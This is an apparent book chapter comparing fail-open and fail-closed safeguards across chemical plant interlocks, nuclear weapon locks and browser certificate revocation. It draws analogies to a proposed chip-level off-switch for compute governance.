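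The formulas in the middle column follow from how long a failure stays hidden. A sensor can fail at any time between two tests, so a failure stays hidden for half the interval on average, which gives λ<sub>DU</sub>T / 2. With one-out-of-two voting, the system loses protection only while both sensors are dead. The probability of that at time t after the last test is about (λ<sub>DU</sub>t)<sup>2</sup>, which averages to (λ<sub>DU</sub>T)<sup>2</sup> / 3 over the interval. Two-out-of-three voting fails if any two sensors are dead, and three sensors make three possible pairs, so the result is three times as large. *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (Groot, 2025) gives equivalent formulas.

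Under two-out-of-three voting, a spurious trip requires false votes from two sensors. Any of the three can give the first, at a combined rate of 3λ<sub>S</sub>. One of the other two must then give the second before the first is repaired, with a probability of about 2λ<sub>S</sub>R. The spurious trip rate is the product of the two, about 6λ<sub>S</sub><sup>2</sup>R.

Suppose each sensor has 0.01 dangerous undetected failures a year and 0.1 false votes a year. Staff test the sensors once a year and repair a false vote within 24 hours, so T is 1 and R is 1/365.

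- One out of one: the system misses 1 demand in 200 and trips spuriously once in 10 years.
- One out of two: it misses 1 demand in 30,000 but trips spuriously once in 5 years.
- Two out of two: it misses 1 demand in 100 and trips spuriously about once in 18,000 years.
- Two out of three: it misses 1 demand in 10,000 and trips spuriously about once in 6,000 years.

Each arrangement of two sensors reduces either missed demands or spurious trips but increases the other. Two-out-of-three voting reduces both, making a missed demand 50 times less likely than with a single sensor and spurious trips about 600 times less frequent.

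Even with voting, designers still have to choose between failing open and failing closed when one of the three sensors is known to be broken. If the logic solver counts the broken sensor as a vote to stop, one more vote will trip the plant, so the remaining pair works as one out of two. If it counts the broken sensor as a vote to continue, both remaining sensors must vote to stop, which is two out of two. Lundteigen recommends the first option because it is more reliable in an emergency. It adds little risk of a spurious trip if repairs take a day, but with no repair for a year, the plant in the example would have about a 20 percent chance of one.

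### When all the sensors share a flaw

A rate of one spurious trip in 6,000 years is not believable, because the calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently. They may have the same manufacturer, sit in the same corrosive air and depend on the same technician. If a designer chooses a level sensor with too small a range, all three sensors will be wrong at the same time.

The usual way to include common-cause failures is to assume that a fixed share of each sensor's failures, written β, affects all the sensors at once. The remaining share, 1 − β, is independent. For two-out-of-three voting, the formulas become:

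- Probability of failing on demand: ((1 − β)λ<sub>DU</sub>T)<sup>2</sup> + βλ<sub>DU</sub>T / 2
- Spurious trips per year: 6((1 − β)λ<sub>S</sub>)<sup>2</sup>R + βλ<sub>S</sub>

The second term in each line is the formula for a single sensor multiplied by β. If β is 5 percent in the worked example, the probability of failing on demand is 0.00009 + 0.00025, or 0.00034. The system now misses about 1 demand in 2,900 instead of 1 in 10,000, and common causes account for nearly three-quarters of the misses. The spurious trip rate is 0.00015 + 0.005, or about one trip in 190 years instead of one in 6,000 years. Common causes account for 97 percent of those trips.

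One-out-of-two voting also loses much of its advantage, going from 1 missed demand in 30,000 to about 1 in 3,600. If only the sensors could fail, this would lower the system from safety integrity level 4 to level 3. But the safety consultancy exida points out that a larger common-cause share slightly reduces the chance that a two-out-of-two system will fail on demand. Either sensor's failure disables that system, so it is better for both to fail together than at different times.

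Adding more identical sensors does not prevent failures that disable all of them at once. If β, the share of failures with a common cause, is 5 percent, no number of sensors can bring the probability of failing on demand below 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000, which is one-twentieth of the probability for a single sensor. If every failure had a common cause, three sensors would be no better than one. The thousands of security blocks in Petrie's chip design have the same limitation if they all rely on one signing key.

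Five percent may also be optimistic. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and suggested a β of 12 percent for shutdown valves, 15 percent for process sensors and 20 percent for fire dampers. A handbook published two years earlier had given 5 or 6 percent for each. The new estimates have a better basis, because earlier ones rested mostly on expert judgment and figures from the nuclear industry. However, the results varied widely between installations, and some installations had no common-cause failures for certain types of equipment. At 15 percent, the three sensors in the example would miss about 1 demand in 1,200, which is only six times better than a single sensor.

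The main remedy is to use different types of components. Norwegian offshore rules require two independent levels of protection for process equipment, and Lundteigen explains that operators usually combine an electronic shutdown system with a mechanical valve that opens by itself under high pressure. A software error cannot disable the mechanical valve. Where a mechanical valve is impractical, a second electronic system can use another type of sensor and hardwired logic instead of a programmable controller.

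### Interlocks that get in the way

Ye warns that operators may switch the system off if frequent spurious trips make them stop trusting it, in which case none of these calculations apply.

Operators at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, bypassed a safety function because a weak heater kept them from meeting its conditions. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) describes the explosion there on August 28, 2008.

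The vessel that exploded, called the residue treater, broke down leftover methomyl, a toxic chemical used to make a pesticide, in a reaction that gives off heat. Operators were supposed to partly fill the vessel with clean solvent, then circulate the solvent and heat it to 135 °C before adding any waste containing methomyl. At that temperature, methomyl breaks down as fast as it arrives. In a cooler vessel, it can build up and then react all at once.

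Interlocks, which block an action until certain conditions hold, enforced this sequence by keeping the waste feed valve shut until the solvent was hot enough and circulating. But several operators told investigators that the heater could reach only about 130 °C. Some had therefore got used to bypassing the temperature interlock and opening the valve by hand when the solvent was 5 to 10 degrees too cool. The reaction then supplied the missing heat. This had worked before because the vessel already contained plenty of hot solvent.

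Bypassing a safety interlock required a password that the operators did not have, but supervisors commonly left themselves logged in during start-ups so that operators could bypass safety systems they found troublesome.

The August start-up was the first since Bayer had replaced the vessel and the control system. Operators bypassed the temperature interlock again, and programmers had left the flow interlock bypassed as well. This time, nobody had filled the vessel with solvent or heated it. At about 4 a.m., an operator began feeding waste into the nearly empty vessel. Because of equipment faults earlier in the process, the waste contained as much as 40 percent methomyl, almost double the usual amount. When the temperature rose that evening, the operator thought the heater was working, but its steam valve was closed and the heat was coming from the reaction.

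The vessel exploded at 10:33 p.m. The control room had sent two workers to find out why the pressure was rising. Both died, one 41 days later. The authorities told more than 40,000 people to shelter indoors.

The Chemical Safety Board called the temperature and flow interlocks the most important layer of protection against a buildup of methomyl. The plant's own hazard analysis had relied on the temperature interlock and the written start-up procedure, and concluded that no further protection was needed. The board also blamed poor training, faulty equipment and unread laboratory results, and found that proper handovers between shifts would probably have prevented the accident. But working interlocks would have kept the feed valve shut despite all these failures.

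Operators bypassed another safety device during the same start-up. The centrifuges, which separate solid methomyl from liquid, kept stopping because of high-level alarms. A faulty relay was also stopping them whenever both centrifuges ran at once. The operators thought the two problems were linked, so they bypassed the level trip. But the alarms were real, because methomyl that should have crystallized was staying dissolved and raising the liquid level. The failed crystallization was also sending too much methomyl to the residue treater.

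In 1993, under a previous owner, an explosion in the same production unit killed one worker and injured two. The investigators recommended revising the procedures for bypassing interlocks, including temporary bypasses during start-up. By 2008, according to the Chemical Safety Board, managers were so removed from daily operations that they did not know some operators were bypassing critical interlocks.

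HSE accepts that plants will sometimes need overrides, and its guidance calls for procedures to authorize, secure, record and review them. Governance chips that fail closed cannot safely have overrides, so if they often stopped lawful work, owners would probably press the licensing authority for longer licenses and larger stocks of spare ones instead.

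## Locks on nuclear weapons

A refinery usually has a safe state to fall back on, but a nuclear weapon can fail catastrophically either by detonating without an order or by not detonating when a president orders its use. An unordered detonation could destroy a city and start a war. Governments that rely on deterrence also fear that an enemy would be more willing to attack if it expected their weapons not to work.

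The political scientist Peter Feaver, who studied civilian control over American nuclear weapons in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), named the "always/never" dilemma. The defense website War on the Rocks explains it as the demand that the weapons always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never when no legal order exists. Another scholar, Scott Sagan, wrote that American commands "have been asked to do the impossible." In the passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he describes the "always" half of the demand as being ready to destroy a huge range of Soviet targets at any hour of any day.

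### A weapon that needs a code

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock in or on a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming or launching it without the right code. The earliest PALs were combination locks with three numbers. Later types took four digits, then six, then twelve.

A short code is easy to find if guesses are unlimited. Someone who tried a new four-digit code every five seconds would get through all 10,000 in 14 hours. Later PALs allow only a few attempts before they lock out. If the limit were ten attempts at a six-digit code, a thief would have one chance in 100,000 of guessing it. The most advanced type also disables the weapon after repeated wrong codes. The details are secret, but outside experts believe a locked-out weapon has to go back to the factory for rebuilding.

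A permissive action link (PAL) fails closed. Without the code, neither a thief nor an officer whose headquarters no longer exists can use the weapon. Lockout, which disables the weapon after a few wrong codes, can also deny it to lawful users, such as a crew that copied the code down wrongly.

### Kennedy's order

In the early 1960s the United States was placing nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in Europe. President John F. Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending more until there were plans to put locks on the weapons, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. American officials worried that an ally might seize a weapon or that a psychotic person might try to fire one.

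In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (June 6, 1962), President Kennedy committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held it. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had estimated that this would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

Wiesner's memo listed four possible aims for a lock, in order of difficulty:

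1. Stop a single psychotic individual.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements for American control.
3. Stop American or allied troops from using the weapons without permission in a crisis or in battle.
4. Make a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that had seized it.

He thought that existing measures already met the first aim, at least in part, and that the proposed locks would probably meet it fully. He was certain that the locks would deter unauthorized use by troops. The locks could not meet the fourth aim until engineers could make a weapon destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. The program also had no hardware for the Davy Crockett, a missile so small that it was hard to fit with a lock, and likely to be close to the front line, where an enemy could most easily capture it.

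Wiesner saw that failing closed had a drawback, since the weapons would not work if the code did not arrive from a higher headquarters. He answered that a code can travel wherever an order to fire can travel, and troops under any real control have to wait for that order anyway. This is a good argument as long as headquarters survives. If it doesn't, a commander can still decide whether to fire an unlocked weapon but not a locked one.

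He also proposed a solution. Any level of command could hold the codes, and in an emergency headquarters could release them to the American custodian in the field, making the weapon as ready as it was before it was locked. Someone would have to decide to release the codes before the enemy destroyed the headquarters.

Many officers resisted the locks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and commanders feared that a faulty lock would disable a warhead in a crisis. Wiesner, however, reported general agreement that the equipment was too simple to make the weapons less reliable. *When your security is too secure*, a 2025 message by Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who has studied the history of PALs, adds a political reason. Bellovin says senior generals thought Kennedy was too young and too liberal, and took his order to install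 the locks as a sign that he distrusted them. He thinks they misread the order and that it came from concern about host countries and about enemy troops overrunning the bases. In 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger found that some types of tactical weapon still had no PAL.

### Eight zeros

Kennedy's order did not cover the Minuteman missiles in silos in the United States. The Department of Defense memo *Permissive link for Minuteman* (August 1963) put off a decision on locks for them until a feasibility report was ready.

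Minuteman missiles did get a coded panel, but accounts of the code conflict. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that the unlock code was eight zeros until 1977 and that every crew knew it. He said Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, feared that crews would not have real codes when they needed them. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported that the military had told Congress that no such code had ever enabled a Minuteman.

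Blair (2015) replied with passages from the technical manuals. The manual in force in 1973 told crews to keep the panel's eight code wheels at zero under normal conditions. The launch checklist had a crew member turn a switch to enable the missiles, with no earlier step for entering a code. The 1978 manual added that step. The manuals do not quite prove Blair's claim, because "normal conditions" excludes an actual launch. He relies on his own memory and that of other crew members for the claim that the wheels stayed at zero during a launch. Bellovin (2004) had objected in *The secret code is 00000000* that Blair confused PALs with "use control systems," a separate category.

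According to Strategic Air Command's own history for 1977, which Blair quotes, the command wanted to let one of the two crew members sleep on duty, so it needed another safeguard against a launch by the one who was awake. It decided to end each launch center's ability to launch independently "by removing the launch enable code" from the center. From then on, the code would arrive with the launch order. So before 1977, crews had the code they needed to enable the missiles, whatever the digits were. Because the lock did not depend on anyone outside the center, destroying the higher command would not have disabled the missiles, but the lock also did nothing to stop the crew from launching them.

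### The navy's safe

American missile submarines went without coded control for another 20 years. In the Naval Submarine League's *Crimson Tide*, retired captain Mel Lyman explains that the submarine force had long argued a lock would be redundant because a launch already needed so many people.

In 1992 a government commission reviewed the safeguards on all American nuclear weapons and recommended locking up a critical component on each submarine. The navy chose the captain's key. It sits in a safe that the crew can open only by working out the combination from a value in the launch message. The system took effect on October 1, 1997. Lyman calls it "use control" rather than a permissive action link (PAL) because it locks neither the missiles nor their launchers.

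The navy took care that the safe would not fail closed by accident. It has two locks with the same combination, and opening either one opens the safe, so a single jammed lock does not keep it shut. This is the one-out-of-two voting used in chemical plants, except that one vote permits the action instead of stopping it. The new system was also not allowed to delay a launch, lengthen the launch message or make the missiles less reliable, and crews had to be able to test it.

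Lyman writes that the commission considered and dismissed the danger of a rogue crew. It was willing to accept a slightly less ready force because the Cold War had ended. The new code also gave a captain a second, independent sign that the order was real. The balance between the two errors had changed because a surprise attack had become less likely.

### When the authority is gone

A lock that fails closed gives an enemy a new target, the few places that hold the codes. Without locks, an enemy who wants to prevent retaliation has to destroy the weapons or count on their crews to do nothing without orders. If every weapon needs a code, destroying those places is enough. Strategists call an attack on a country's leadership a decapitation strike.

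One defense is to keep the codes in more places. Suppose each holder independently has a 10 percent chance of dying in an attack and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of leaking the code. With five holders instead of one, any of whom can release the weapons, the chance that all five die in an attack is 1 in 100,000, but the chance of a leak rises to about 1 in 200 a year.

In Russia, the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase that can send a permission code, and command posts need the code from at least two of them (Ryabikhin, 2019, *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*). With the same assumed risks, the chance of losing two or more holders would be 2.8 percent, and the chance of two leaking in the same year would be about 3 in a million. These figures assume that the holders die independently, which might not be true of three officials in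 the same capital.

Another defense is to give permission in advance. In late 1959, President Eisenhower approved instructions that let a few top commanders use nuclear weapons if they could not reach the president in time, as the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) shows. Burr's *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (2001) describes the limits. The instructions covered only major attacks on American territory or forces, although an overwhelming conventional attack on troops in Europe could qualify. The permission lapsed as soon as a commander could reach the president or a successor.

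One passage in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* applies only if a nuclear attack on the United States has occurred, "as authenticated through prescribed procedures," and contact with the Joint Chiefs is impossible, so losing contact alone was not enough. The text on what the commander could then do is still secret.

In January 1961 Bundy warned Kennedy that a subordinate commander who could not reach him might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative." Two years later Defense Secretary Robert McNamara worried that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. Kennedy let the instructions stand anyway, and in 1964 McNamara recommended an updated version, which President Lyndon Johnson approved. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited sources who said some elements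 of it still existed in 1998.

Advance permission to use nuclear weapons is of little use to a commander who lacks the codes, so a state with locks has to give commanders both. The more widely it distributes the codes, the less the locks protect against its own officers.

### Britain's letters

Britain has Trident missiles like America's but no PALs. Gower (2019), a retired rear admiral who worked on nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, attributes this in *United Kingdom* to the country's policy of "last resort." He points out that Britain is fairly small and that an overwhelming strike could destroy both its leaders and its means of sending an order. A submarine that needed a code from London might then be unable to fire, so each one sails with all the information it needs to launch.

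In Britain, only the prime minister can order a nuclear launch. In a crisis, he or she may name deputies to take over that decision if he or she dies. In case the deputies die too, each new prime minister writes a letter to the captain of every missile submarine, and nobody else knows what it says. A captain who suspects that Britain has been destroyed must complete a long series of checks before opening the letter.

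These letters of last resort give the captain the authority's last instructions to follow when the authority is gone. The letter may tell the captain not to fire. *Trident on the Radio* (Arms Control Wonk, 2008) notes that Denis Healey, a former defence secretary, told the BBC he would have decided against retaliating. Gower argues that the letters deter an enemy whatever they contain, because the enemy can't rule out an order to retaliate.

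The Royal Navy also seems to have found locks insulting. When officials planned to fit them to British weapons, the Navy replied that it would be "invidious to suggest" that its officers might defy orders, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2007), relaying a BBC report. Britain therefore relies on the crew's discipline. Two officers other than the captain must authenticate a launch order, but no outside code physically prevents a crew from launching without an order.

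### Perimeter and "fail-deadly"

A fail-deadly system attacks when its own side's command is lost. This goes further than failing open, which leaves a weapon usable but does not fire it. Fail-deadly systems are meant to remove the incentive for a decapitation strike, since killing the leaders would trigger the retaliation that the enemy hoped to prevent.

The best-known example is the Soviet Union's Perimeter, which Western writers often call "Dead Hand." Ryabikhin describes it as a duplicate command system, meant to guarantee a launch if the normal command system is destroyed. Special rockets would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles. The Russian defense ministry dates its introduction to 1986, and the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was still in service.

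Accounts differ on how much of this is automatic. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) summarizes interviews that an American contractor conducted with former Soviet officials after the Cold War. One general said that the Soviets had explored an automatic trigger, found it too dangerous and unreliable, and stopped developing it. Several other officials said that the Soviets had deployed one, to be switched on only in a crisis.

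Valery Yarynich, one of Perimeter's developers, described a partly automatic system. Once a senior official had turned it on, it would use seismic, radiation and pressure sensors to look for signs of nuclear explosions. If it detected them and then found that the lines to the General Staff no longer worked, authority to launch would pass to the officers on duty in a deep bunker. On this account, Perimeter is closer to Eisenhower's instructions than to a doomsday machine, because people still decide whether to launch.

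Yarynich also thought that Perimeter made a mistaken war less likely, because a leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would still be possible if the warning proved true. But RAND researchers list a false indication of attack in the system as one of three routes to an accidental nuclear war. Both could be true, and Perimeter's net effect on the risk depends on how often sensors and communications would fail together when no attack had happened.

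### How far the comparison with chips holds

Decapitation is also a danger for Petrie's off-switch. An attacker who destroyed every copy of its signing keys would eventually stop every chip that relied on them, so a hostile state would have a reason to try. Nuclear states that feared decapitation mostly kept some way to use their weapons without the central authority. The United States put coded control on its submarines only after that fear had eased.

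Operator resistance is also a problem for chips. The command in charge of the Minuteman crews cared most about readiness, so it kept the lock and its code in the same room. A chip's owner cannot write a valid license, but a licensing authority under pressure from its customers could issue licenses that last for years, which would have much the same effect.

The remedies carry over less well to chips because they rely on trust in the person holding the weapon. A letter of last resort works because the captain is on the same side as the prime minister and will leave it sealed. A smuggler given a sealed emergency license would open it right away. Eisenhower's commanders could confirm for themselves that an attack had happened before they treated silence as permission. A chip would need similar evidence that the authority was gone, from a source its owner could not fake. A chip that ran freely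 once the authority disappeared would also give some owners a reason to attack the authority, whereas a submarine crew gains nothing from the death of its government.

Nuclear locks also have less to do because the weapons are guarded. Wiesner's locks could not stop an organized group that had seized a weapon, but they could delay it while soldiers tried to get the weapon back. A smuggled chip may stay in hostile hands for its whole working life. Ukraine's case is closer to that of a smuggled chip. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile on its territory but could not use it, because Russia controlled the locks and the command system. Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give the weapons up. The locks had evidently held for a few years against a state with physical possession, though Ukraine was negotiating over the weapons and may never have seriously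 tried to break the locks. Pakistan's reaction to the idea of American locks is also relevant to chip exports, because Pakistani officials feared that the locks would contain a hidden kill switch.

Warheads and accelerators differ most in how often people use them. A locked warhead can sit in a bunker for 30 years at no loss to anyone, while an accelerator that stops for an hour costs its owner money. But constant use would also let owners discover a faulty chip lock at once, whereas a PAL that rejected the correct code might go unnoticed until a test or a war. Saltzer and Schroeder observed the reverse in computers, where wrongful refusals are noticed quickly. Weapons crews have to look for them with regular exercises.

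## Web browsers and unanswered revocation checks

Web browsers check credentials so often that their makers soon learned what happens when a check gets no answer. In the early 2010s, nearly all browsers failed open, accepting the certificate anyway. The web now relies less on asking whether each certificate has been revoked and more on certificates that expire quickly, which fail closed because they stop working unless renewed.

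### How the check works

A website proves its identity with a certificate, a file that ties the site's name to a public key. An organization called a certificate authority signs it, and the browser follows the chain of signatures up to a root certificate that came with the browser. Anyone who steals the site's private key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires, unless the authority revokes it and the revocation reaches browsers.

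Authorities can publish lists of revoked certificates, or they can answer questions about one certificate at a time through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). An OCSP check works as follows:

1. The site sends the browser its certificate, which contains the address of the authority's OCSP server.
2. The browser asks that server about the certificate.
3. The server returns a signed statement that the certificate is still good or that the authority has revoked it. The statement is typically valid for a few days.
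4. The browser loads the page or refuses to.

If no statement arrives, a hard-fail browser rejects the certificate and a soft-fail browser accepts it.

### Why browsers failed open

Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, tested browsers through a proxy that passed on connections to websites but answered every revocation check with an error (*Revocation doesn't work*, post on his blog ImperialViolet, 2011). Internet Explorer 8 and Safari loaded the page with no sign of a problem. Firefox also loaded it, but removed the mark that shows a site has passed stricter identity checks. Chrome showed a small warning that Langley expected most people to ignore.

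He thought stricter browsers could do more harm. If a large authority such as Verisign corrupted its revocation database and took six hours to rebuild it, hard-fail would disable large parts of the web for those six hours. Sites might then decide not to use encryption at all.

ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) adds that hard-fail would attract attackers, who could take down many websites by flooding one OCSP server with traffic. Certificate authorities would have to pay for the defense, and Langley doubted that they could afford it. Hard-fail would also cause problems on ordinary networks such as hotel Wi-Fi, which often requires guests to log in on a secure page but blocks all other traffic, including OCSP, until they do. The browser would refuse to open the login page because it could not reach the OCSP server, so guests could not log in.

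In *High-reliability OCSP stapling and why it matters*, an article for the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, Sullivan also worries about false warnings, which teach people to click through real ones.

*Google's Certificate Revocation Server Is Down* (2018) reports that Google's OCSP server later went down, apparently for about two days. Chrome users noticed nothing because Chrome did not use OCSP by then. Edge, Safari and Firefox loaded pages without an answer from the server. One person who had set their browser to hard-fail could not open any Google website. If every browser had used that setting, nearly everyone would have lost access to Google.

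But soft-fail also made the servers less reliable. Sullivan writes that some authorities had outages lasting several days without affecting any websites, so they had little reason to fix slow or broken servers. Cloudflare found one authority whose answers were valid for only an hour, with each new one taking effect just as the old one expired. At another, about one request in six failed because some servers had broken without the authority's knowledge. Because soft-fail caused hardly any wrongful refusals for users to complain about, nobody had been forced to repair the servers that browser makers would have needed for hard-fail.

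### Why failing open gave little protection

In ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), Langley compares soft-fail revocation checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash." To use a stolen key against someone's browser, an attacker has to intercept that person's connection to the website. An attacker who runs a fake Wi-Fi hotspot, or a government that controls the cables into a country, can also block the OCSP request, and a soft-fail browser will then accept the revoked certificate.

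An attacker close to the website's servers is a harder case for Langley's argument, because the visitor's OCSP request travels by another route. In 2011 he accepted that revocation would work against such an attacker, but by 2014 he had two replies. The attacker could save a "good" OCSP answer from before the revocation and present it until it expired, usually some days later. And anyone who controls a site's traffic can pass a certificate authority's test of site ownership, so the attacker could get new certificates from one authority after another. Langley called soft-fail "completely useless," which is probably a little strong, since some attackers are careless.

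The checks also slowed browsing. In Langley's 2012 figures, the median successful check took about 300 milliseconds and the mean was nearly a second, so a minority of checks must have been very slow. Each check also revealed to the authority which site the user was visiting. Google therefore planned to drop online checks from Chrome, and by 2014 the browser no longer made them by default in most cases.

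Langley made an exception for checking signatures on programs. Someone who emails a malicious program to a stranger usually has no control over the stranger's network, so even a soft-fail check forces the attacker to do something much harder than sending an email.

### Stapling and pushed lists

With OCSP stapling, the website fetches the signed answer itself and sends it to the browser along with the certificate. This removes the browser's extra request, and the authority no longer learns who is visiting. Stapling does not stop an attacker with a revoked certificate, who can leave the answer out and let the browser soft-fail.

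Must-staple was meant to close this gap. It is a marker in the certificate that requires the browser to refuse the connection if the certificate arrives without a revocation answer. An attacker cannot remove the marker without invalidating the certificate authority's signature, and cannot get a fresh "good" answer for a revoked certificate.

Must-staple fails closed, but it makes the website's operator responsible for fetching the answer, and the operator wants the site to work and has days to do it. Cloudflare showed that this could be reliable. It fetched answers centrally, replaced them before they expired and retried failed requests. Most answers lasted about seven days, so one failed request rarely mattered, and Cloudflare sent valid answers on more than 99.9 percent of connections. Petrie's off-switch gives a chip's owner much the same responsibility.

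Few websites adopted must-staple. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that is now the web's largest certificate authority, says in *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* that must-staple never won wide browser support and that popular web server programs handled stapling in ways that risked serious downtime. Only a very small share of its customers asked for must-staple. Operators who chose it gave their sites a new way to go down in order to protect against a theft that might never happen.

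Browser makers had more success sending out lists of revoked certificates in advance. Chrome began using its update system to deliver a daily list of important revocations, and Firefox has a similar one. A browser that misses an update still fails open, but the attack is harder because the attacker has to block every update from the moment the certificate is revoked, instead of blocking an online check only during the attack. A smuggler could block every update to a chip just by keeping it offline.

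Chrome's list was too small to hold all revocations. Langley acknowledged this in 2014, when a serious flaw in widely used encryption software led many sites to revoke their certificates at once. Mozilla has since developed a compressed format, CRLite, that is meant to cover far more revocations.

### Apple's slow server

Macs use OCSP to check software developers' certificates, a use that Langley thought worthwhile. EFF, a digital rights group, explains that if a developer ships malware or loses a signing key, Apple can revoke the developer's certificate, and Macs will then refuse to open that developer's apps. Apple had previously relied on a list stored on each Mac. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac*, a revocation could take two weeks or more to reach every Mac through the list, but OCSP cut this to minutes. OCSP also spread mistakes faster, and Macs had recently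 blocked some old HP printer software after an accidental revocation.

On November 12, 2020, the day Apple released a new version of macOS, apps from other companies began taking minutes to open, and some did not open at all. The problem also affected Macs running older versions and lasted for several hours.

The checks were supposed to fail open. When a Mac was offline or could not reach Apple's OCSP server, it opened the app without checking. But as SentinelOne's *What Happened to My Mac?* explains, this time Macs could reach the server, which was responding very slowly. Apps were delayed while trustd, the program that handles the check, waited for an answer. Daring Fireball's *MacOS Big Sur Launch Overwhelmed Apple's CDN* (2020) links the slowdown to demand for Big Sur, which had overloaded the network Apple used to deliver its files.

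Apps opened again when the connection to Apple was cut completely. *Apple Server Outage Makes Mac Apps Hang on Launch* (2020) collects reports from that day, including one from the developer Jeff Johnson, who found that blocking trustd's connection to Apple worked. Disconnecting the Mac from the internet also worked. An attacker could use either method to get around the check.

Apple had decided what a Mac should do if a check went unanswered, but trustd never treated the check as unanswered. A rule for failing open or closed needs a time limit, after which a missing reply counts as a failure. In Langley's figures for browsers, the average successful check took almost a second, so a limit of one second would have cut off many checks that were about to succeed. A limit of several minutes would be little better than none. Petrie's chip avoids this problem because its allowance keeps falling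 as the chip works, however long the authority takes to reply.

Engineers also have to test a slow server separately from a missing one. Langley's proxy would not have exposed Apple's mistake, because it returned its errors immediately. A better test would use a server that accepts the connection and then sends nothing.

Apple kept the checks on after the failure, which preserved the protection against malware. Four days later, it promised to introduce an encrypted version of the check, "strong protections against server failure" and an opt-out setting for users within the following year.

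### Replacing revocation with expiry

In 2011, Langley had suggested instead that certificates be valid for only a few days. An authority could then revoke one by not renewing it, and browsers would not need to check for revocation. An authority could be down for six hours without anyone noticing, and only an outage of several days would cause trouble. Petrie later proposed the same dead man's switch for chips.

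The industry has adopted a slower version of the idea. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. Apple proposed the change, and all four browser makers that voted supported it, as did 25 authorities. Five authorities abstained and none voted against. A browser needs only a clock to check an expiry date, and CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues that browsers enforce these dates very reliably, whereas revocation services are often slow, incomplete or unavailable.

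Let's Encrypt moved faster, switching off its OCSP service on August 6, 2025, and now publishes only revocation lists. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason, because OCSP showed the authority which sites people visited. The service was also expensive to run, handling about 340 billion requests a month, or more than 140,000 a second, at its peak earlier that year. Google Trust Services postponed the end of its own OCSP support to May 1, 2026, after some users asked for more time to remove their dependence on it (*October 2025*, 2025).

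Let's Encrypt has also offered certificates that last 160 hours, just over six days, to all its customers since January 2026. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, explains that someone who steals a site's key may otherwise be able to use it for up to 90 days, because revocation is unreliable. The six-day certificates are optional, and Let's Encrypt had no plan to make them the default because many customers have not fully automated their renewals.

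As of December 2026, the industry limit is 200 days and Let's Encrypt's default is 90. DigiCert, another authority, lists the remaining steps for the industry, and Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* gives its own:

| Certificates issued from | Industry maximum | Let's Encrypt default |
|---|---|---|
| March 15, 2026 | 200 days | 90 days |
| February 10, 2027 | 200 days | 64 days |
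| March 15, 2027 | 100 days | 64 days |
| February 16, 2028 | 100 days | 45 days |
| March 15, 2029 | 47 days | 45 days |

### When renewal breaks down

Certificate expiry fails closed even if the authority was down and could not renew the certificate. When certificates lasted more than a year, few of them depended on an authority being available in any given week, but with 47-day lifetimes, all of them will need renewing about once a month.

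Renewing early limits this risk. Let's Encrypt recommends replacing a certificate about two-thirds of the way through its lifetime, which leaves 30 days on a 90-day certificate and 15 on a 45-day one. Slashdot's *The EFF's 'Certbot' Now Supports Six-Day Certs* reports that Certbot, EFF's free renewal program, renews certificates halfway through their lifetime if they last less than ten days, which leaves 80 hours on a six-day certificate.

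The outages that certificate authorities have reported recently fit well within these margins. Let's Encrypt's *2025.12.16 ACME API Outage* (2025) reports that staff misapplied a network setting on December 16, 2025, and no one could get a certificate for 45 minutes. A site that renewed on schedule could wait and try again. Under hard-fail OCSP, an outage of the same length could have blocked visitors to sites with valid certificates.

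A website can also get its certificate from another issuer, while a chip that accepts licenses from only one authority has no alternative. Chrome's program for trusted authorities has 43 owners, according to *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026), and the browser accepts a certificate from any of them. An operator whose usual authority is down for a week can switch if the renewal software allows it or someone is there to change it.

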